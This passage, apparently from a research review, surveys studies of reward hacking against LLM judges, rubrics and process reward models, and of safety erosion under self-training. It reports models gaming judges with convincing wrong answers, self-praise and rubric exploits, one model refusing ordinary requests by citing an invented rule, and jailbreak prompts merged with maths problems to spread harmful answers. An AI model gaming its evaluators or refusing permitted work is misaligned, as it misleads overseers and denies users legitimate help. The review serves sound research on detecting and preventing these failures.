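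HedgeTune can also tune *soft best-of-n*, which picks one of the n answers, each with probability proportional to e^(λ · score). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and at very large λ it is ordinary best-of-n. In the experiment with the artificial error in the top 5%, the tuned version had about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 samples onward. An operator using ordinary best-of-n could have recovered some of that difference by taking fewer samples.

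Most of the effort goes into measuring true quality in the first step. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model as a judge, or a reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. This saves human labor, but it can't correct errors that the substitute shares with the deployed judge. The calibration also happens only once, so an operator would need to repeat it after changing the model, the judge or the mix of tasks. True quality can have more than one turning point, so a search for a single one may stop at the wrong place. Plotting the whole curve from the same data is safer.

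### Capping the effect of a high score

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a method that tolerates a large number of samples. Their pessimistic selection chooses among answers above a cutoff, c, with probabilities that rise in proportion to the score:

new(y) = old(y) · max(0, (score(y) − c)/β)

The cutoff makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets how cautious the selection is. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, selection can make an answer at most 11 times as common, however many samples the operator takes. Best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as common.

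Huang and colleagues tested both methods on Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with four reward models as judges. The questions came from GSM8K (school arithmetic), the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, and the harder MATH benchmark. The table shows the percentage increase in accuracy over the model's ordinary answers, first for best-of-8,192 and then for pessimistic selection.

| Judge (billions of weights) | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
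|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4) | −5.6 / +0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | +3.3 / +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2) | +4.1 / +5.6 | +7.6 / +14.3 | +15.4 / +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3) | +12.1 / +12.0 | +25.4 / +24.5 | +41.7 / +41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7) | +13.1 / +12.4 | +16.2 / +21.1 | +21.7 / +26.7 |

Best-of-8,192 was worse than an ordinary answer in only two of the twelve cases, both with the weakest judge. Pessimistic selection helped most clearly with that judge on GSM8K. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error, which is about five points on MMLU.

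The comparison also favors the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for it while best-of-n had to use all 8,192 samples. A later paper, *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), observes that the method struggles to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n. The method mainly protects against taking too many samples, and choosing β well still requires some ground truth.

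### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Pessimistic selection treats every high score with the same suspicion. Yu, Wu and Block try to single out the scores that deserve it. Their method, which they call caution, trains a small network to predict the judge's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network should predict familiar kinds of answers well and unusual ones badly, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity:

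adjusted score = score − λ · prediction error

Training the network requires questions and the model's own answers, but no reference answers. Yu, Wu and Block trained it only on GSM8K questions, then took up to 512 samples from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with OASST as the judge. The table shows the highest accuracy at any number of samples, then the accuracy at 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
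|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |
| Both (caution) | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On GSM8K with 512 samples, caution was 9.6 points more accurate than the judge alone. Its peak accuracy was 3.3 points higher, so it did more than recover the accuracy lost to oversampling. Accuracy with caution still fell by 1.5 points after the peak.

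Selecting answers by familiarity alone, without the judge's score, came within about a point of the full method on GSM8K and beat it on the other two benchmarks. Much of what the familiarity measure detects may be formatting. The model's instructions required a final number after a special marker. On one question, a wrong answer that didn't follow this format ranked first out of 1,000 by the judge's score, and caution moved it to 996th. On another question, caution moved a correct, properly formatted answer from 976th to first.

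The scores on the other benchmarks are also low, probably because the grading program couldn't read many of the answers. Lin and colleagues measured 43.9% for the same model on MATH-500 before any further training, several times the scores here. The 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard is far worse than guessing would get, since most of its questions are multiple-choice. Picking typical answers probably raises scores partly by making the answers easier to grade. That is useful, but it makes the results weaker evidence that caution selects better reasoning.

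The theory behind caution assumes that the judge is exactly right about familiar features of an answer and that no other features affect true quality. If either assumption fails, unfamiliarity is a poor sign of error. If a mistake is common and the judge makes it too, the wrong answer will look familiar and keep its high score. If only 2% of the answers to a hard problem are correct, the correct ones may look unfamiliar. In a loop that trains on its own outputs, an exploit can also become familiar to a network that the operator retrains on recent answers.

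Larger networks predicted the judge's representations with about half the error of small ones, but final accuracy was lower, at 78% to 80% compared with 81% to 82%. Yu, Wu and Block explain that a network that predicts too well also reproduces the features of unusual answers, so it no longer flags them.

### When a safety filter comes first

Many operators remove unsafe answers with one model and then rank the rest with another. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) studied what happens to the unsafe answers that the filter misses. They used 714 prompts from collections that test whether models produce harmful content. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each prompt, Llama Guard 3 filtered them, and a reward model called Beaver chose among those that passed. A separate classifier from HarmBench then checked whether the chosen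 answer was unsafe.

When Wachi and colleagues ranked answers with the Beaver reward model, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. When they replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, the share fell to 6.8%. The answers and the filter's decisions were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from how the two models ranked the answers.

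Drawing more samples makes it more likely that a safe answer is available, but it also gives unsafe answers more chances to outscore it. With one sample, an unsafe answer that passes the filter is selected because there is no alternative. With 256 samples, a safe alternative was missing in only 1.6% of cases, but in a further 11.7% under Beaver and 5.3% under Skywork, a safe answer passed the filter and an unsafe one outscored it. The model's weights never changed, so this problem is different from the loss of refusal behavior in agents that adapt.

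A filter's average accuracy doesn't determine how safe the whole system is. Wachi and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which 39% of answers are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the rest. The unsafe answers that pass have lower true quality, but the scorer's random errors on them are five times as large. With one sample, 2.3% of the chosen answers were unsafe. With 8,192 samples, 99.96% were unsafe, because large errors almost always raised the score of some unsafe answer above those of all the safe ones.

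Pessimistic selection limited the rise in unsafe choices under Beaver. Under Skywork, it did worse than best-of-256, with 8.7% unsafe choices against 6.8%. Pessimistic selection keeps the result close to the mixture of answers that the filter lets through, so it also loses part of the benefit of a scorer that ranks safe answers higher. Only a better filter improves that mixture. Since every prompt was adversarial and the final safety labels came from another classifier, these percentages don't indicate how often ordinary users would receive unsafe answers.

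### Judging every step

In step-by-step search, a judge called a *process reward model* scores partial reasoning so the system can abandon a bad start early. One version, *beam search*, keeps a fixed number of partial answers (the beam width) at each step. It can't return to a discarded path, so if the judge underrates every path that could have led to the right answer, later scores can't correct the mistake.

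*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search guided by a process reward model with plain repeated sampling. The measure was coverage, the share of problems for which at least one completed answer is correct. On GSM8K, beam search was more than 20 percentage points ahead with a single answer. By 16 answers it had fallen behind, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points.

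Search fell further behind on harder problems. With DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-weight model, and one answer, search led by 8.5 points on the easiest MATH problems and by 2.5 on the hardest. With 32 answers, it trailed by 11.6 points on the easiest and 37.8 on the hardest. Noisy training labels for the process reward model may have increased the losses, but search also fell behind with a judge that estimated the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with that judge, the system discarded a path that could still have succeeded.

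Yu, Li and Wang counted only completed answers, which favored search because it had generated eight candidate steps for each step it kept. But measuring coverage favored repeated sampling, because a problem counts as solved if any of the 32 answers is correct, even if no one identifies which one.

Longer reasoning gives the judge more opportunities to make a mistake that the search can't recover from. If a search has a 2% chance at each step of discarding every path that could still succeed, it has only a 55% chance of keeping such a path through 30 steps. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) proves that such risks compound across steps. It also cites Cinquin and colleagues (2025), who found that tree search with a process reward model can do worse than best-of-n, and that the gap grows with depth and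 on unfamiliar problems.

Their remedy is to keep a more varied set of partial answers. Similar answers are likely to share the judge's errors, so the method chooses the set with the highest value of

total score − B · √(sum of similarities)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs in the set, including each answer paired with itself, and B reflects how unreliable the judge is. Two identical partial answers incur a penalty of 2B, while two completely different ones incur 1.41B. A near-duplicate therefore needs a considerably higher score to displace a different approach. The method improved search by an average of 17% to 35% without retraining the model or the judge, and it beat the alternatives in 14 of 16 settings. Yu, Li and Wang had earlier found a similar benefit with a simpler method. When they chose paths at random, favoring those with higher scores, the system kept a viable path up to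 11.8 percentage points more often.

### When a wider search hurts

The effect of beam width depends on the judge. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of score in the same search, the model's own confidence in its text and a score from a process reward model. The paper tests three models on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. The table shows accuracy at width 1, where the system makes no selection, and at width 4, where it chooses among 16 candidates at each step.

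| Model | Own confidence | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 → 71.4 | 71.7 → 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 → 54.3 | 59.2 → 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 → 38.5 | 42.3 → 51.2 |

Dalal and colleagues attribute the losses to noise. In their theory, a correct candidate is better than a wrong one by Δ, each score has a random error of typical size σ, and search stops helping beyond

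n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

candidates. This gives about 2.6 candidates when Δ equals σ and 91 when Δ is three times σ. The formula marks roughly where the best-scoring wrong candidate overtakes a single correct one on average, but that isn't the point where search becomes worse than no search. With one correct candidate among 16 and Δ equal to σ, the correct one gets the highest score about 26% of the time, while a random choice would find it only 6% of the time.

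Random errors of the same size for all candidates can waste search effort, but they can't make search worse than choosing at random. If the losses for Llama and Mistral are real, the confidence score must have systematically favored some wrong steps, perhaps because they were fluent. The standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 and 2.7 points, so chance may explain part of the losses. The process reward model showed no such decline, but Dalal and colleagues tested no width above 4, where a single run took about a week for each subject.

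*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) held the beam width at 4 and varied the number of continuations for each partial answer. With 12 continuations, a new way of training the judge beat training on final outcomes by 4.9%. A judge trained on pseudo-labels did much worse, and its results varied more with the number of continuations.

Beam search can fail even when its scores contain no estimation error. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) constructs cases in which the search discards every path to the best answer unless its width grows exponentially with the length of the answer. Each score combines the prospects of all continuations of a partial answer, so a path with many fairly good endings can outrank a path with one excellent ending.

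### What an exact check can fix

When a system can check answers exactly, accuracy doesn't decline with larger n, because a new sample can't displace a correct answer that has already passed the check. But *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a significant gap between best-of-n with a learned judge and selection with perfect knowledge of which answers are correct. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey, describes a persistent gap for process reward models.

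Yu, Li and Wang give automated theorem proving and code generation as examples of tasks where a program can select a correct solution. Proofs fit this description better, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. A test suite covers only the cases its writers included, so with enough samples the system may return a program that passes every test but fails on other cases.

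An exact check at the end can't recover paths that a learned judge discarded along the way. Beam search fell far behind repeated sampling on coverage, which is the accuracy a system would reach with a perfect final check. An operator who has an exact check and can run dozens of attempts may therefore do better to sample complete answers independently and check them all. With only one or two answers, search guided by a learned judge still did better in these experiments.

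## Experiments on how judges hold up when optimized against

When a task has no exact check, the obvious response to reward hacking is to use a better judge. Developers usually compare judges on a fixed set of answers that people or a stronger model have already ranked. But in an adaptive loop the answers change, and as the loop continues, the judge scores more and more answers that it tends to overrate.

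### Why test accuracy is a poor guide

Suppose two judges each grade 95% of the answers in a test correctly. The first judge's mistakes follow no pattern. The second gives full marks to any answer that contains a certain phrase, and 5% of the test answers are bad ones that contain it. The judges are equally accurate on the test, but a model that trains against the second can learn to put the phrase in every answer and always get full marks.

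The answers used to test a judge also tend to come from models other than the one being trained. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training the judge scores only that model's answers, so its accuracy on other models' answers can be misleading.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, used a simplified model of training to work out which of a judge's errors matter. An error usually does little harm if the wrong score is still below the model's average score at the start, or if the model almost never produces that answer. Some errors even help, because training on accurate scores can stall at a mediocre answer if the model gives it often and rarely gives an excellent one. A judge that underrates the mediocre answer can then speed up progress. Shang and colleagues also built accuracy measures that weight errors by their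 likely harm. These usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

The result about rare answers gives little assurance when optimization never stops, because the initial probability of the misjudged answers needed to keep the effect of the errors below a given size falls exponentially with the length of training.

Fixed tests are more useful for best-of-n selection than for training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its benchmark strongly predicted how well reward models picked among samples. This is probably because selection doesn't change the model that produces the samples. For training, the results also depended on whether the reward model and the trained model came from the same family.

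### Judges that reason before scoring

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, tested whether judges that reason before they score are harder to exploit. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the "gold-standard" judge in place of human raters. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold-standard judge. The researchers then trained three small language models against these judges and had the gold-standard judge score the models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

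Every model trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score from that judge while their gold-standard scores fell. Using larger judges delayed the fall and let gold-standard scores peak higher, but didn't prevent the fall. A penalty on drift didn't prevent it either. Models trained against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion weights did much better and also got high scores from the gold-standard judge.

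The judges' agreement with the gold standard before this training didn't predict the outcome. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with gold standard | Result of training against it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with gold-standard rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
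| 4B, reasoning learned by imitation | 85.9 | High gold-standard scores |
| 8B, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | High gold-standard scores |

The judge with the closest agreement failed, and two judges with almost the same agreement produced opposite results.

When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the Llama model had learned to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits. It cited a rule it had invented and added text praising its refusal. The gold-standard judge gave such answers high marks, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn about the pattern.

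The high gold-standard scores therefore reflected more effective reward hacking. This is plausibly because judges that imitated the gold-standard judge's reasoning also acquired its blind spots, so an exploit that worked on one worked on the other. The same risk applies to any experiment that uses a model to measure true quality, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did.

The gains also carried over to another judge. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model, the Llama model scored 89.6% in creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the harder prompts. A version trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers reached 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, also by deceiving the judge. The two Qwen models didn't score nearly as well on Arena-Hard, so the exploit doesn't always transfer. But if an operator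 had checked the Llama model with this second, unrelated judge, the results would have seemed to confirm an improvement that hadn't happened.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied judges that see a question and a proposed answer but have no answer key. Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer school arithmetic problems and judge its own answers, then trained it to prefer the ones it had accepted. Zhou kept its accuracy low by preventing it from reasoning at length when it answered. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed, so training against the judge had caused the gap to widen in the first experiment.

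The model's wrong answers became more convincing to the judge, which accepted 65% of them before training and 91% afterward. But when Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, this rate rose in only three of five runs and stayed roughly level in the other two.

The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the error rate, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. When Zhou let Qwen3-4B reason at length, its accuracy was about 84%, which limited the gap to about 16 points, and the actual gap was 9 points. An agent has the most room to exploit the judge on tasks it usually gets wrong, and those are often the tasks on which an operator most wants improvement.

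Telling the judge to work out each problem for itself helped little, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then made it write down its own answer before comparing that with the proposed one, and the rate fell to 1.2%. The proposed answer was in view both times. If the judge really works independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, so

false acceptance rate ≤ 1 − judge's own accuracy

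The judge could solve 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at 7%. The 71.9% rate is far above that, so the proposed answer must have influenced the judge's working.

Zhou also used an independent judge as the training reward. This judge solved each problem without seeing the proposed answer, and it accepted no wrong answers in three runs. The method prevented exploitation, but the model's accuracy at arithmetic stayed about the same. The experiment was unusually favorable to the judge, which solved 93% of the problems while the model it judged solved only about 20%. An operator with such a judge could use the judge's answers instead of the model's.

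Having the judge answer first is less reliable when the judge struggles with the task. Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs, then compared how often they accepted the program they picked with how often that program worked. Answering first narrowed the gap from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion weights, but widened it from 59 to 64 points for one with 1.7 billion.

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined this weakness with stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote solutions to four small programming tasks in 12 rounds of eight, and each round built on the two best-scoring solutions so far. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Hidden tests measured whether the programs were correct. The table shows how many of the 96 solutions in each of two runs scored at least 0.8 out of 1 but failed the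 hidden tests.

| Task | Ordinary judge | Judge that answers first | Judge's correct solutions in three separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| Reading durations written as text | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 | 0 |

On the other two tasks, Sonnet wrote correct programs from the start and nothing went wrong.

In the interval task, the winning program merged intervals that didn't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge identified the line that caused this and cited it as a reason for a perfect score. When the judge wrote its own solution before scoring, that solution was correct and the error disappeared. In the duration task, the judge's solution accepted badly formed input. One run ended with programs that did exactly as well on the hidden tests as this faulty solution, while the other ended with almost fully correct programs. Gozel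 concludes that when the judge answers first, the score is only as good as the judge is at the task.

Gozel recommends having the judge attempt the tasks beforehand and testing its answers, which cost about 15 pence for Opus. This check is sensible, but the results don't fit the prediction perfectly. Opus solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, and it committed to a single solution in each of the two runs. If its true success rate was one in three, it had about a one-in-nine chance of starting both runs with a correct solution, so the complete success on that task may have been partly luck.

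A smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, solved the interval task in all three attempts. When Haiku was the ordinary judge, only 4 of the 96 programs in a single run scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. An operator therefore can't assume that the most capable model overall will be the best judge of a particular task.

Gozel also inspected the default judge settings in eight popular evaluation frameworks. Of 24 relevant settings, none made the judge answer first, and nine used the kind of instruction that left the false acceptance rate at 71.9% in Zhou's study. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated judges, so has an interest in such findings. However, Gozel published the records others need to check them.

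Having the judge answer first also requires a task where a program can check whether its answer matches the agent's. Two good briefs on charging stations may have little in common, so even if the judge wrote its own brief, a mismatch wouldn't show that the agent's was bad.

### When a rubric becomes the reward

For this kind of work, developers often reward each answer according to the share of rubric criteria it meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on medical and scientific questions. The GPT-4o-mini judge agreed with a panel of three leading models on 76% to 83% of criteria, while the GPT-OSS-120B judge agreed on 92%.

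At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With the weaker judge, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but the stronger judge made about a seventh as many.

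A better judge helped, but it couldn't fix the rubrics. When the panel used the rubrics to compare medical answers from before and after training with the stronger judge, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubrics, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can easily list facts that an answer should mention, but they can't list every false or irrelevant statement it might add. The overall ratings came from models, not doctors, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once.

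Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known errors in a judge to see when a model would start exploiting them. The judge added a bonus to its normal score whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as particular words, good wishes to the reader, a fixed layout or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with one bonus at a time on two sets of tasks. The model began to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, between steps 68 and 478.

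The model found a bonus sooner if the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. Self-praise was more common in poor answers early on, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit it. The first exploits to spread may therefore look like good work, which would make them hard to spot by reading the outputs. The two runs without reward hacking involved features that were probably rare in those tasks, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the model would have found them with longer training.

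On a medical benchmark, training with the normal judge raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. But after training on the other set of tasks, the self-praising model scored higher on Arena-Hard than the normally trained one, 10.5 to 8.5. Arena-Hard is judged by a model, so it too may have rewarded the exploit.

Models now write many rubrics. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 such models on 150 tasks where the supplied evidence couldn't support the answer the question demanded. One task asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the documents reported no prevention trials. One model's rubric gave full credit for 0.0%, as if a lack of trials proved the drug had no effect. An answer that claimed 0.0% scored 100, while an honest answer that explained the lack of evidence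 scored 36.

To measure how often rubrics could be exploited, Qin and colleagues had another model write answers that aimed for a high score by any means. They counted an exploit when the dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one. Exploits occurred on 8% of tasks with the best rubric writer and 26% with the worst. On 45 especially difficult tasks, the rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics that followed a prepared statement of what the evidence allowed had no exploits on these tasks. This is partly by design, because the same statement determined which answers counted as dishonest. Real operators also seldom have such a statement.

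The exploitation rate depends heavily on which model judges whether an answer is dishonest. Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only this judge, and the rate was 33% with one model, 67% with another and 76% with a third. The study is good evidence that models write exploitable rubrics, but not of exactly how often they do.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to settle on one template that satisfies them all, but the method can't penalize a fault that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair the rubric before training.

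### Groups of judges

An operator might expect several judges to catch one another's mistakes. How much they help depends on how often they make the same ones. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the group carries about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

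*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that using different model families or prompts didn't remove the errors they shared.

Groups of judges can still be useful, because an operator needs ground truth to know which member is best. In Kohli's main test, the group was about as accurate as its best member, and in two others it was 2.5 and 6.5 points less accurate. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labeling for online shops, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the group still outperformed every member. Judges from the same family shared more errors than judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding another prompt.

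These figures describe answers that nobody had optimized against the group. Zhou tested that harder case by combining judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and accepting an answer only if all three did. Before any training, this group accepted about 44% of the model's wrong answers. After the model trained against the Qwen judge alone, the group accepted 65%.

In another experiment, Zhou used the whole group of three judges as the reward, and the share of wrong answers the group accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The single judge had reached roughly 90%, so requiring unanimity gave some protection. But the share accepted by a larger Qwen judge that was not used in training also rose, from 56% to 85%. To satisfy all three judges, the model had apparently learned to make errors that were more widely convincing, which makes an outside judge less useful as a check.

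### Why easy checking matters

Zhou's model trained on its own judgments and became more convincing without becoming more accurate. He and colleagues got a better result with the Countdown puzzles described earlier. The model exploited its own checks for a time but then recovered, and its true accuracy rose throughout.

The two tasks require very different kinds of checking. Four numbers can be ordered, combined and bracketed in up to 7,680 ways, so finding a combination that reaches the target may take a long search. Checking a proposed solution takes three small calculations and a comparison with the given target. But when a judge sees an answer to an arithmetic word problem without any working, it has to solve the problem again to know whether the answer is right.

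Easy checking may also explain the recovery. Training favors whatever earns the reward most reliably. If the check passes nearly all correct solutions but only some wrong ones, solving the puzzle eventually earns reward more reliably than exploiting the check, provided the model can find correct solutions. Zhou's model had little chance of finding them because it couldn't reason at length. He and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would account for steady progress even while many rewards were still wrong.

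They argue that the reliability of outside checks, such as running code or verifying a formal proof, doesn't change as a model improves, whereas rewards based on the model's confidence change with the model. This is a strong argument for having a program do the checking wherever possible, but it applies less fully to their own experiment, where the model checked itself.

A program can only partly check much of what agents produce. It can confirm that a brief quotes its sources correctly, but not that the brief describes the business soundly. Basing more of the score on easy checks leaves less to exploit, but an optimization loop can still exploit whatever the judge has to estimate.

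## Experiments on whether safe behavior survives adaptation

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, to ask before doing something irreversible, and to admit when they don't know. A loop that scores only task success doesn't reward any of this and may count a refusal as a failure.

Suppose an agent receives some harmful requests, and its judge gives 1 for completing a request and 0 for refusing it. Under the formula for idealized training with β = 1, each full update divides the odds of a refusal by e, or about 2.7. An agent that at first refuses 99% of these requests would refuse 83% after three updates and 40% after five.

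An agent that adapts to only harmless requests can become less likely to refuse harmful ones, because the same weights, instructions and memory affect how it responds to every request. This can happen even though the score doesn't directly penalize those refusals.

### Votes on harmful requests

Khattar, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, mixed harmful requests into TTRL, which rewards a model for agreeing with its own majority answer. They trained two small models on AMC mathematics problems, with and without added jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). They used a separate safety model to measure how often the trained models gave harmful answers to jailbreaks. A longer version of the study, by Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), covers five models.

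Training on mathematics alone had little effect on safety. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of harmful answers to one collection of jailbreaks started at 22% and stayed between 21% and 25%. When the training data also included jailbreaks, harmful answers usually became less common. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers to three collections of jailbreaks before and after this mixed training.

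| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27 → 5 | 41 → 3 | 74 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22 → 10 | 36 → 2 | 82 → 94 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 18 → 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 → 1 | 35 → 16 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 88 |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL amplifies whatever the model already tends to do with the added prompts. Qwen2.5-1.5B fits this conclusion, since it became safer where it was already fairly safe and more harmful where it was already mostly harmful. Qwen2.5-0.5B doesn't fit, because it gave harmful answers to 74% of the Llama Artifacts prompts before training and to none afterward.

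This may be because the program counts the last token of each answer as its vote. Khattar and colleagues point out that refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful answers end in many different ways. If 26 of 100 answers are refusals with the same ending, they can outvote 74 harmful answers whose endings differ. TTRL therefore amplifies the most common ending, which may not come from the most common behavior.

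The added jailbreaks also made the models worse at mathematics, an effect that Khattar and colleagues call a "reasoning tax". In the original study, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 37.7% on the AMC problems after training on mathematics alone, but only 29.6% to 35.5% after mixed training. Llama-3-8B reached 10.8% after training on mathematics alone and 0% to 5.7% after mixed training. Less practice could explain part of the gap, since the mixed runs included fewer mathematics problems. The longer study therefore extended the mixed runs from 250 to 350 steps, and accuracy was still lower in all 15 combinations, by 1.5 to 14 points. Equalizing practice would have taken 400 steps, because the jailbreaks made the dataset 60% larger. But less practice can't explain why eight of the nine Llama runs ended below the untrained model's accuracy.

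The training logs suggest a broader breakdown. Llama-3.2-1B often output that a problem was a classic one with the answer 0, even when this was wrong. A model that gives stock answers to everything also gives fewer harmful ones, so some of the apparent gain in safety may be a loss of ability.

An attacker can do more damage by combining a harmful request with a mathematics problem in one prompt, so that the answers that earn the reward also contain harmful content. In the original study, this raised the share of harmful answers to other jailbreaks from 23% to nearly 35% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and from about 1% to 45% for Llama-3-8B. The models' mathematics scores fell to 19.1% and 3.3%, respectively. With a different collection of jailbreaks, however, Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers rose somewhat for 100 steps and then returned to its starting level. Khattar and colleagues also tried a filter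 that gives a reward only if the majority answer is a number. It removed the side effects of ordinary jailbreaks in the one model they report, but the combined prompts got past it because their answers end in a number.

Safety can also decline without an attacker. When Khattar and colleagues added 50 ordinary instructions, instead of jailbreaks, to the mathematics problems, all five models gave more harmful answers, by 2 to 16 points. The smallest increases may be noise, since one model's rate of harmful answers varied by a few points even when it trained only on mathematics. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the models learned to comply with requests in general. But agreement on the last token is an almost meaningless reward for following open-ended instructions, so a loop with a more suitable judge might behave differently.

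### Self-training on harmless problems

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that change their own model, memory, tools or workflow. To test changes to the model, they compared systems before and after self-training. Some used Absolute Zero, a method in which a model invents programming tasks, solves them and has its answers checked by running code. All the models that trained on data they had generated became less safe, and the two they tracked over 200 steps declined gradually. Another agent, which had trained itself to use a computer, stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites. Safety training after the self-training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

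Several of these were base models, which normally have little training in refusing requests. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) started with three small models that refused 96% to 99% of harmful requests. After 500 steps of self-training with either Absolute Zero or a method that rewards majority answers, the models refused only about 70% to 75%.

It is unclear why Liu, Fu and Ho found such a large loss of safe behavior when Khattar and colleagues found almost none from training on mathematics alone. Liu, Fu and Ho trained for twice as many steps, with four times as many items in each step. They also counted refusals, while Khattar and colleagues counted harmful answers, and an answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless.

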